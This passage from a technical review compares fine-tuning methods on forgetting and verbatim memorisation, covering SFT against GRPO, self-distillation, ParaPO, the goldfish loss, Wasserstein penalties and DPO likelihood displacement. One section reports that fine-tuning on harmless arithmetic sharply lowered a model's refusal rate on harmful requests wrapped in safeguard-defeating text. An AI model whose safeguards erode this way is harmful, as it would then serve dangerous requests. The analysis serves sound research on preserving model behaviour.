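The main baseline is full SFT, which trains for three epochs on the combined data from the cold start and GRPO. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting with CMRC, a Chinese reading test whose answers are passages from the text. GPT-5.2 compared the outputs of the two final models without seeing the references. The overlap score is BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines.

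| | Overlap | Similarity | CMRC average | CMRC F1 | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, cold start | 0.395 | 0.559 | – | – | – |
| Translation, GRPO | 0.452 | 0.716 | 46.97 | 65.79 | 33.5% |
| Translation, full SFT | 0.601 | 0.828 | 41.82 | 62.99 | 59.2% |
| Headlines, cold start | 0.220 | 0.577 | – | – | – |
| Headlines, GRPO | 0.253 | 0.640 | 45.10 | 65.20 | 51.2% |
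| Headlines, full SFT | 0.310 | 0.650 | 44.20 | 65.30 | 35.1% |

GRPO improved on the cold start in both tasks, so the model learned some Tibetan from the reward. In translation, full SFT was much better by every measure, including the similarity that GRPO optimised. The model trained with GRPO may have forgotten less simply because it learned less. Zhang and colleagues present the two set-ups as matched, but GRPO used a learning rate 40 times smaller than SFT's and made one pass through the data instead of three. A fair test would compare the models at equal translation quality, for example by stopping SFT early.

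The headlines are better evidence for tolerance of wording, since an article can have many good headlines, while a translation has to follow its source closely. The judge preferred the GRPO model's headlines even though they shared fewer words with the references, but no human raters checked these judgments. The two models had practically the same CMRC scores, so the experiment shows a gain in quality but hardly any reduction in forgetting.

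Even the translation result may partly reflect the form of the answers. The usual CMRC average is the mean of F1, which measures overlap with the correct passage, and the exact-match rate. If Zhang and colleagues used this formula, the exact-match rate was 28.2% after GRPO and 20.7% after SFT. That gap of 7.5 points would be much larger than the 2.8-point gap in F1, so much of the loss could come from answers that run a few words too long or too short. The judge's instructions describe the source texts as Tibetan, so the translations were apparently in Chinese, the language of the test. Most of them described images. SFT may therefore have changed how the model writes Chinese. This would also help explain why SFT on Tibetan headlines did so little harm, though the headline set was also less than a fifth as large.

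The title's "without alignment tax" goes further than the results. Zhang and colleagues don't give the original model's CMRC score, so the table can't show how much either method lowered it. Both methods made the model worse at predicting the CMRC texts, with perplexity rising from 13.6 to 17.3 after GRPO and to 25.8 after SFT. The average KL divergence from the original model on these texts was practically the same for both, at about 0.04.

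They also fine-tuned the two translation models on 1,000 headlines to see which had learned more useful Tibetan. The GRPO model reached a similarity of 0.569, the SFT model 0.546 and the original model 0.470. ROUGE-L was almost identical for the GRPO and SFT models. This suggests that SFT's large lead in translation did not carry over to another task, although GRPO's small advantage again appears only in the measure it had trained on.

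### Soft targets for single tokens

In *Soft Alignment Objectives for Robust Adaptation in Machine Translation*, Štefánik and colleagues (2022) had already proposed using semantic similarity to counter forgetting. They adapted translation models to new domains, such as a particular kind of document, and argued that ordinary training quickly makes a model worse in other domains because it assumes a single correct prediction. Their objectives build the target for each position from the similarity between possible tokens and the reference, so they don't require reinforcement learning.

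Suppose the reference is "mother" and the similarities give targets of 0.55 for "mother", 0.40 for "mom" and 0.05 for "father". Model A from the earlier calculations gives these words probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so the gradients would be −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05. With the exact-token loss they are −0.70, +0.60 and +0.10. The model has to change much less to fit the similarity-based targets. In practice "father" might get a larger target, since it is also closely related to "mother".

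In one version of the method, the model predicts each token from the reference's preceding words, as in SFT; in the other, it continues text that it generated itself. Štefánik and colleagues report that their objectives reduced forgetting while preserving the gains in the new domain, with negligible extra computation. The objectives give the model a graded target at every token, instead of one score per output as the Tibetan reward does.

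### Rewriting the references

Another remedy keeps the exact-token loss and changes the references. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The model first sees each instruction with its original answer and writes its own response, using that answer as a guide. For mathematics, a program compares the response's final answer with the original's and restores the original reference if they differ. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers with ordinary SFT.

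Yang and colleagues tested SDFT on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. The table compares SFT on the original references from three datasets with SFT on rewritten versions. The safe rate is the share of harmful requests the model refused even with added text meant to defeat its safeguards. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training references | Tool use | Mathematics | Code | Safe rate | Win rate |
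|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Tool use, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Tool use, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Code, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Code, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

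Rewriting usually helped preserve old skills without weakening the new one. The fall in the code score from 13.4% to 9.8% is weak evidence, since it amounts to only six of the test's 164 problems. The win rates changed most, probably because answers in the mathematics set are terse and the model learned to answer everything tersely. That is more a change of style than a loss of knowledge. The safety results are stronger evidence of a real loss. Training on harmless arithmetic cut the safe rate from 88.9% to 54.8%, and rewriting recovered only about a third of the difference. It also failed to preserve tool use after training on code.

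With rewritten references, the loss still accepts only one wording, but that wording is closer to what the model would have written. The results suggest that much of the damage comes from references being worded differently from the model's own writing, and that developers can reduce that damage without changing the loss. *RAFT* (2026) uses a similar rewriting step and warns that rewritten answers can drift from the original meaning. Checking the final number doesn't catch errors in the explanation. Rewriting would also have helped little at the start of the Tibetan experiment, because the model could barely write Tibetan and so couldn't have put the answers into its own words.

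A newer method, also named SDFT, avoids fixed references altogether. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a copy of the model as a teacher and put an example answer, or demonstration, in the teacher's prompt. The student doesn't see the demonstration and writes its own answer. At each position, as *iSDFT* (2026) sets out, the teacher's probabilities for the next token v are

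T(v) = π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c)

where x is the prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ the student's own words so far and c the demonstration. Training moves the student's probabilities towards T by minimising the KL divergence between them. If the demonstration contains "mother" but the teacher would still say "mom" at this point, the student feels little pressure to change. The method thus tolerates paraphrase to the extent that the model does so itself after reading the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues report higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and substantially less forgetting. *iSDFT* argues that the student should not always move all the way to the teacher, and makes the strength of the pull adjustable.

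### Own outputs or tolerance of paraphrase

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning with a similarity reward accepts wordings other than the reference and trains the model on its own outputs. Several experiments suggest that training on its own outputs is what helps the model keep its old skills.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on other tasks. The reference answers for SFT came from a larger Llama model. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on general knowledge, SFT raised accuracy on that task by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in nearly all cases. REINFORCE, an older algorithm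 without GRPO's comparison within groups, also caused little forgetting but produced smaller gains on the trained task.

They then varied the source of the SFT data. Training on correct answers that the original model had generated once, before training, still led to severe forgetting. Training on fresh answers that the current model generated at the start of each epoch led to little or none, and accuracy on the new task was as high as after SFT. This qualifies the 2024 results on rewriting, because references in the model's own words apparently don't prevent forgetting if the model keeps training on the same ones as it changes.

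*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. RL again caused less forgetting than SFT. The paper also tested, on science questions, whether this advantage came from penalising wrong answers. A method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that used both good and bad examples caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

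Tolerance of paraphrase could still explain these results, because the rewards in these experiments checked only whether an answer was correct, not how it was worded. Even the repeated SFT of Chen and colleagues kept every correct answer, however the model had phrased it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a model by reinforcement learning with a reward for exact wording, then test its old skills. Zhang and colleagues came close when they trained a Tibetan model with BLEU and the language check, but they report only how similar its outputs were to the references, not its CMRC score.

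Reinforcement Pre-Training is a partial substitute. The model kept its skill at mathematics despite the strict reward, whereas ordinary next-token training on the same text largely destroyed that skill. However, only the model's final prediction had to match the text, so most of what it wrote did not.

Štefánik and colleagues separated the two factors more directly, in small translation models. Ordinary training reduced quality outside the new domain by 27%. Training on similarity-based targets, with only the reference text as context, reduced it by 3%. Training on random targets, with the model's own output as context, reduced it by 6%. Either change alone therefore prevented most of the forgetting. Because random targets carry no information about meaning, the 6% result also shows that a gentler objective can protect old skills without recognising paraphrases.

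A simpler experiment in *RL's Razor* suggests why both can work. A small network had to label an image of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an even digit. These labels are like paraphrases of one answer. SFT on an arbitrary choice of correct labels caused more forgetting than RL, which accepted them all. But SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original probabilities caused less forgetting than RL. Across methods, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting here and 71% in the language models.

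For model A, the nearest distribution that uses only correct words drops "father" and rescales the others, to 0.33 for "mother" and 0.67 for "mom". Its KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.105, compared with 1.204 for putting all the probability on "mother". A paraphrase-tolerant objective allows training to reach this nearest distribution, and sampling from the model during training tends to lead there. An exact-token loss could also reach it if the references came in those proportions, which is easy to arrange for ten digits but impossible for whole sentences.

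Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that a preference for certain wordings can cause forgetting by itself, at least in a simple linear model that outputs one token. Suppose the right answer to an old question is yes, and the model scores "yes" and "yep" at 0.2 each and "no" and "nope" at 0.1 each. The reference answers for a new task are correct but always use "nope" instead of "no". If the new prompts are similar to the old question, SFT might move its scores for "nope" to 0.3 and "no" to −0.1. The average score for a negative answer is still 0.1, but "nope" now has the highest score, so the model gives the wrong answer. The total probability of the two positive wordings is still higher than that of the two negative ones, at 52% to 48%.

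In this model, RL with a reward for correctness keeps the two wordings equally likely and avoids this mistake. In simulations of eight successive tasks, the difference in forgetting between SFT and RL disappeared when the references used all wordings equally and training averaged over a very large number of examples. With only 25 examples per task, SFT still made more errors than RL, presumably because each example shows just one wording, even if all wordings are equally common in the full set. The harm can also be temporary. Liang and colleagues show that continued SFT on the new task eventually removes the errors on both tasks, given small enough steps and unlimited data.

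## Verbatim copying: training a model to prefer paraphrases

A model that has learned one wording too well may repeat it word for word. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases into the training text and then compared the model's probabilities for both. After as few as four copies, models favoured the inserted paraphrase at a rate above chance. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) mixed repeated book passages into 83 billion tokens of training text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 repetitions before it could recite much of a passage, while an 8-billion-parameter model needed only about 16.

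A language model that recites its training text can infringe copyright, expose private data or plagiarise. In *ParaPO* (short for paraphrase preference optimisation), Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models not to do this. They gave each model pairs of texts with the same meaning, one memorised and one paraphrased, and trained it to prefer the paraphrase.

### From memorised passages to preference pairs

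The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, and writes the next 32.
2. ROUGE-L compares each continuation with the real one. The 16,000 passages with the closest match, each 96 tokens long, become the training set for that model.
3. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rewrites each passage in different words, with instructions to keep the meaning and roughly the length.
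4. DPO trains the model for two epochs with the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected text.

No prompt precedes the two texts, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss for one pair depends only on how far each text's log-probability has moved from its starting value:

−log σ(0.1 × (change for the paraphrase − change for the original))

Suppose the log-probabilities of a pair change as follows during training.

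| | Original passage | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −60 | −150 |
| Log-probability after training | −90 | −152 |
| Change | −30 | −2 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Afterwards, the term inside σ is 0.1 × (−2 + 30) = 2.8, and the loss is 0.059. The loss has fallen by more than 90% even though the paraphrase's log-probability has dropped by 2. Such a drop can happen when the two texts in a pair are very similar. The original is still e⁶² times as probable as the paraphrase, so the model has come to "prefer" the paraphrase only relative to where it started.

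This is still enough to prevent most copying. If the drop of 30 in log-probability is spread evenly over the 96 tokens, the log-probability of a 32-token continuation falls by 10, which makes the model about 22,000 times less likely to sample an exact copy.

The procedure does not check that the two texts are equivalent. In one published pair, a hospital's staff come to work "with the simple aim of changing the world", and in the paraphrase they share a goal of "making a profound impact". The paraphrase is close, but a person can make a profound impact without changing the world.

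### Copying before and after

Chen and colleagues measured copying in two ways. In the first, the model continued the opening of a web page or a book that was not in the ParaPO training set. A continuation counted as copied if its ROUGE-L against the real text was above 0.5, so partial copies counted too. In the second, the model wrote stories, poems and speeches, and they measured the percentage of 11-grams in its output that also occur in the Pile. A separate test asked for the opening of a named book or poem, where an exact quotation is the right answer.

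The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. All figures are percentages.

| | Web copying | Book copying | Creative-writing overlap | Quotations recalled | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Unlearning the books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Next-token training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 63.9 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
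| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 63.7 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| ParaPO on memorised passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 61.2 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

ParaPO reduced copying on every measure, but the model scored 2.8 to 4.5 points lower on the tests of general ability. The losses were smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, whose knowledge score dropped by about a point while its mathematics and reasoning scores rose slightly. Its web copying fell from 35.3% to 29.5%, and its creative-writing overlap fell from 15.1% to 10.2%.

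The unlearning method in the table, negative preference optimisation, uses only rejected texts and lowers their probability. Developers have to choose the material to forget, which in this case came from the same book dataset as the test. The method eliminated copying from books but barely reduced copying in creative writing. ParaPO's training pairs came from web pages, yet it also cut book copying by nine tenths, so what the model learned applied beyond the passages it was trained on.

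The most important result for the wider question about tolerance is that next-token training on the paraphrases hardly changed copying. The model learned a second wording of each memorised passage with no penalty on the first, and removing the copying required penalising the original. This makes sense, because a prompt that supplies the opening of the original puts the model in a context that the paraphrase never contained. Training on other wordings raises their probability in their own contexts and leaves the memorised sequence mostly intact.

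Chen and colleagues conclude that memorised passages are crucial to the method. That is clearly true for books, but on web text, training on random passages produced 9.0 of the 11.8 points of improvement. An instruction-tuned model wrote all the paraphrases, so even a pair with no memorised text teaches the policy to move from ordinary web prose towards that model's style. This may explain part of ParaPO's effect.

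After ParaPO training, the base model's stories may still contain a good deal of borrowed text. The overlap for sequences of length 11 fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but for sequences of length 5 it fell only from 99.0% to 98.4%. ParaPO mainly shortened the copied stretches. No human readers judged whether the stories had become better or more original.

Ordinary post-training reduced copying at least as much as ParaPO. Tulu3-8B is a chat model built from the same Llama model by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with no special measures against copying. It scored 19.9% on web text, 1.2% on books and 8.7% in creative writing, all lower than the base model with ParaPO, and it still recalled 28.0% of the quotations. Some of the reduction may be because a chat model responds to a bare passage instead of continuing it, but that can't explain the lower score in creative writing.

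### A switch for wanted quotations

ParaPO reduced the base model's ability to quote from 26.5% to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a version of Tulu3-8B to copy or paraphrase depending on the system prompt, the instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Each training pair carried either "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes". The paraphrase was preferred with "No", as before, and the verbatim text was preferred with "Yes". The best version also used general preference data for half of its training pairs, to protect the model's other abilities.

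| | Web copying | Book copying | Creative-writing overlap | Instruction following (IFEval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 78.2 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| With a prompt not to copy | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | – | – | 17.3 |
| With ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 5.5 |
| With the switch, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 76.2 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
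| With the switch, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 71.9 | 23.9 | 10.5 |

(The paper repeats the first row's ability scores for the prompted model, so the table omits them.)

When the switch allows copying, the model quotes almost as well as it did before ParaPO, which shows that the training suppressed the memorised text without erasing it. When the switch forbids copying, the model's copying of web text falls much further than it does with an ordinary instruction not to copy.

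However, the off setting lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, an automatic rating of chat answers, from 34.8 to 23.9. In a version without the general preference data, the same setting reduced web copying to 0.1% but also lowered the chat score to 5.2, so that model seems to have avoided copying partly by answering badly.

No single setting gives both low copying and good quotation. The developer has to know in advance which one a request needs, and some requests need both, such as a request for an original speech that opens with the first line of the Gettysburg Address. Chen and colleagues used only two fixed system prompts and left more varied ones to future work.

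### Aversion to a wording

ParaPO's loss treats different wordings differently, unlike the sum loss over sets of synonyms. If the model gave the original and the paraphrase equal probability at the start of training, the loss would still be 0.693, and training would still lower the original's probability. The wording of the training text still determines what the model learns, but training makes that wording less likely instead of more likely.

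ParaPO also reduced the probability of text outside its training set. Across 10,000 other web documents, the reduction was largest for the passages that had been most probable. Chen and colleagues think the model had probably memorised these passages. But a passage can also be highly probable because its wording is standard, and users often need standard wording.

The legal effect of a licence or statute depends on its exact words, so replacing "shall" with "may" turns a duty into a permission. A lawyer who asks for a standard clause wants it verbatim. The loss of quotations suggests that ParaPO would also make a model worse at reproducing such text, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

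A programmer can rename a local variable without changing what the program does, but a call to a library function fails if its name is wrong. The paraphraser's instructions cover code as well as prose, but none of the ability tests involved programming. Copied code is still a problem, because its licence may restrict how the user can distribute the result.

Names are probably safer. A good paraphrase keeps them, as the hospital example does with "Nashville, Tennessee", so a name usually appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, and the training effects for and against it partly cancel. This depends on the paraphraser, which could reword a book title like any other phrase.

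### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A year before ParaPO, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, weakened the exact-token loss itself. Their goldfish loss skips a fixed share of the tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for skipped tokens and 1 for all others, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. Skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones. With k = 4, the loss skips one token in four.

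If the loss skips "mother" in a sentence, model A from the earlier calculations receives no gradient on any of its three words, so their probabilities don't change. The loss therefore penalises neither a paraphrase nor a mistake at that position. At the other positions it still trains the model to predict the exact token. The method can still break up long copies, because an exact copy needs every token to be right. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that reproduces each memorised token with probability 0.999 recites 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and guesses correctly with probability 0.95, it recites them without error 1% of the time.

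The skipped tokens have to be the same every time a passage appears. If they were chosen at random on each pass, with k = 4, only one token in sixteen would remain untrained after two passes. Hans and colleagues instead compute a hash, a number that looks random but depends only on the preceding tokens (13 of them in one recommended setting). They skip the next token if the hash falls below 1/k. If the hash depended on only seven tokens, the model might never learn the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

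In a deliberately extreme test, Llama-2-7B was trained for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared 50 times each. With the goldfish loss at k = 3 or 4, its overlap with those passages was close to that of a model that had never seen them, and its benchmark scores were about the same as with the ordinary loss. The goldfish loss requires extra computation, because at k = 4 a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

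Later tests on larger models mostly confirm these results from 2024. Xu and colleagues skipped only 2% of tokens, with a 50-token window. After 128 repetitions, their 8-billion-parameter model had a ROUGE-L above 0.95 on most passages when trained with the ordinary loss and below 0.4 when trained with the goldfish loss. Unrelated texts score about 0.18, so some copying probably remained, and it still increased with model size. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that exact copying fell to the level of unseen text in models of 70 and 405 billion parameters, apart from a small rise in the larger model, which had probably memorised some of the skipped tokens before the experiment began.

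The largest test is *Apertus* (2025), which describes open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens with the goldfish loss. The models showed no measurable copying of book passages that appeared up to 128 times in identical form, except for 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these works, with different line breaks or spacing, and a single changed token alters the hash that determines which tokens the loss skips. Because the loss skips only 2% of tokens, a token skipped in one version still counts in another about 98% of the time.

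*Apertus* treats these passages as failures of the method. Many users would disagree about the Constitution, where only an exact answer is correct. The goldfish loss doesn't distinguish texts that people want word for word from other texts, but near-duplicates happen to preserve the texts people quote most. ParaPO tends to do the opposite, because it selects the passages a model can recite for training.

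### Whether the content was still memorised

A model with a low overlap score may still have memorized the wording. Xu and colleagues found that recall was strongest when a short prompt matched the beginning of the model's context window in training, and that it dropped sharply when the prompt started slightly later in the text. A test with badly placed prompts would therefore miss much of what a model can recite. The method of choosing tokens during generation also affects the result. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that random sampling nearly doubles the risk of leaks compared with always taking the most probable token.

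A model can retain the content of its training text even when it doesn't reproduce the exact wording. In the extreme Wikipedia test, the goldfish model reproduced no article exactly, but its continuations had a BERTScore of 75% against the real ones. The score was 97% for a model trained with the ordinary loss and 5% for one that had not trained on the articles. Hans and colleagues conclude that paraphrases might still leak. An attacker who already had a text could also usually tell whether the smaller goldfish model had trained on it. One method recognised 88.5% of the training passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

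ParaPO shows a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues prompted Tulu3-8B to write stories and checked each one for events and characters borrowed from an existing book. After ParaPO training, the share of stories with more than four borrowed events fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, but the share with more than two borrowed characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address this kind of copying.

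Measures against verbatim copying can turn exact copies into paraphrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. Mild steering cut the share of exact copies from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were not exact copies yet had an embedding similarity above 0.8 rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of the copies had apparently become close variants. The two shares combined still fell from 84% to 60%, and to 37% with the strongest steering, so the model also reproduced less of the content. High embedding similarity doesn't prove that an output leaks anything, since two texts on the same subject can be that similar without one copying the other.

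A model can learn what a function does without memorising any one version of its code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counts near-duplicates in the training data of OLMo-3, an open model. Python functions that the model reproduced in similar text had an average of 4.8 near-copies in that data. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour averaged fewer than one near-copy, but 83 versions that did much the same thing in different code. We would expect this from an exact-token loss on varied data, because the model can learn the meaning that many wordings share. Such learning is useful for a standard sorting routine but harmful for a company's confidential algorithm, and a measure of verbatim overlap would miss it in both cases.

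## Preference training: paraphrases in the penalty, the pairs and the reward model

Preference training doesn't require a model to reproduce a reference text, but wording still affects the result in ways that have little to do with meaning. The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as much for a synonym as for a mistake. DPO can push a model towards the opposite of what raters preferred if both outputs in a pair say nearly the same thing, and a reward model may rate answers differently when someone rewords them. Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem, but because the fixes either treat similar texts as equal or stop comparing them, they can also erase differences in tone, certainty or politeness that some users care about.

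### The cost of replacing a word

Suppose the starting model gives "mother" a probability of 0.8, and "mom" and "father" 0.1 each. Training then moves 0.7 of the probability from "mother" to one of the other words.

| | mother | mom | father | KL divergence | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that moved to "mom" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.456 | 0.07 |
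| Policy that moved to "father" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.456 | 0.70 |

The KL divergence is 0.7 × log 8 in both cases, because it compares each word's new probability only with its old one. The Wasserstein distance, or transport cost, also depends on how far the probability moves. In this example "mother" and "mom" are 0.1 apart and "father" is 1 away from either of them, so the Wasserstein distance is a tenth as large for the synonym as for "father".

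Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, replaced the KL penalty with a cost of this kind. It is defined as

W(π, π₀) = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the distance between words i and j, and Pᵢⱼ is the amount of probability that moves from word j in the starting model to word i in the policy. The minimum is over all plans P that turn π₀ into π.

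Finding the exact minimum for a whole vocabulary, at every position of every rollout, would take far too long. Na and colleagues therefore subtract a small bonus, H(P)/λ, for plans that spread the probability more widely. H is the entropy of the plan, and λ was 100. The best plan then has a simple form:

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ × exp(−λCᵢⱼ) × vⱼ

An algorithm finds the numbers u and v by rescaling the rows of P to match the policy, then the columns to match the starting model, and repeating this 10 to 50 times. To save more time, it considers only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and the 128 most probable tokens under each model, plus the token the policy chose. A training step took 2.5% longer than with the KL penalty.

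The calculation also gives the penalty for each token. The quantity φᵢ = (log uᵢ)/λ is the rate at which the cost rises as the policy gives token i more probability. When the policy writes that token, training subtracts β × φᵢ from its reward. Suppose the policy has moved 0.35 of probability from "mother" to each of the other two words, leaving "mother" with 0.1 and the others with 0.45 each. Before multiplying by β, the penalty is then about 0.11 higher for "mom" than for "mother", and about 1.01 higher for "father". Under KL, it is 3.58 higher for either word.

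The published formula for φ has a minus sign that contradicts the derivation and would reward the policy for drifting. The sign is probably a misprint, because the penalties Na and colleagues measured rose with the KL penalty (correlation 0.92).

### Comparisons with KL and other penalties

In the main experiments, Na and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on the Reddit summarisation task that Stiennon and colleagues used and on a dialogue task with preference data from Anthropic. For each penalty, they tried a range of values for β and kept the best model. They then had GPT-4o compare outputs on 50 random prompts, and repeated this five times. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4o preferred each model to the SFT model and to the model trained with the KL penalty.

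| Penalty | Summaries, against SFT | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against SFT | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| χ² | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

The Wasserstein penalty beat KL in about 61% of comparisons on both tasks, though no humans rated the outputs. The advantage was smaller with other models. It won 56.0% with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on dialogue and 53.2% with Gemma-7B on summaries. With about 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points, so the result for Gemma-7B, the largest model, is consistent with no difference.

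Total variation should be a useful control, because it equals the transport cost when all pairs of different words are equally far apart. Its poor results seem to show that the distances between words matter, but the published formula for the alternative penalties may have put them at a disadvantage. For total variation, the penalty on a token is ½ × |π/π₀ − 1| × π₀/π. If the policy has halved a token's probability, the penalty is 0.5. Training that treats this as a fixed penalty lowers the probability further, although raising it would bring the policy closer to the starting model. If the code worked this way, only the comparison with KL is informative.

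It is also unclear how much of the gain came from measuring meaning. On summaries, the win rate against KL fell from 60.8% to 53.6% when the algorithm ran for 30 rounds instead of 10, which should make the distance more accurate. Some of this drop may be chance. The distances come from the model's token embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, so they can't reflect that "attached" can replace "placed" for a sticker but not for a runner. The penalty also compares the two models one position at a time, so it doesn't account for paraphrases that reorder clauses.

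Na and colleagues tested whether the penalties reflected meaning by comparing them with BERTScore, which measured how similar the policy's outputs were to the starting model's. Lower Wasserstein penalties went with higher similarity, but the correlations were only 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue. The corresponding correlations for KL were 0.17 and 0.02.

*ENIGMA* (2025) applies a similar transport cost to the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for a text, which do depend on context. It trains without a KL penalty, which it describes as current best practice for GRPO. Developers who train this way have no KL penalty on paraphrases to remove.

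### How a small preference can change the tone

A small penalty for swapping synonyms makes the policy more sensitive to differences in reward between them. Suppose the reward for "mom" is 0.2β higher than for "mother" or "father". Under KL, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so "mom" rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. Under the transport penalty, moving probability from "mother" to "mom" adds 0.1β per unit to the penalty and 0.2β to the reward, so the best policy moves all of it and "mom" ends up with 0.90. The entropy term hardly changes this at λ = 100. A slight bias towards informal words in the reward model would make the policy informal nearly everywhere, including in formal texts such as obituaries.

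The same could happen to expressions of certainty. "May" and "will" occur in similar positions and probably have similar embeddings, so a policy might change "the drug may help" to "the drug will help" with little penalty if raters tended to like confident answers. A KL penalty discourages such changes because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. It protects the starting model's tone and caution along with its arbitrary choices between synonyms.

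In one published example, the new transport penalty tolerates a small change of meaning. Asked "What fair is the largest fair in Massachusetts?", the policy began its answer with "The largest fairs in Massachusetts include". The transport penalty for "fairs" was small, while the KL penalty was large. Na and colleagues present this as correctly recognizing similar meaning, but the user had asked for one fair and got a list.

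### Preferring "No" to "Never"

DPO has a different problem with similar texts. Its loss can fall while both outputs become less likely, as with ParaPO's pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to other good answers, but that probability can also go to answers that mean the opposite.

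They showed this by asking models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

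Pairs with opposite meanings were safer. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. Tracking only the exact preferred token would have made this look like a serious failure.

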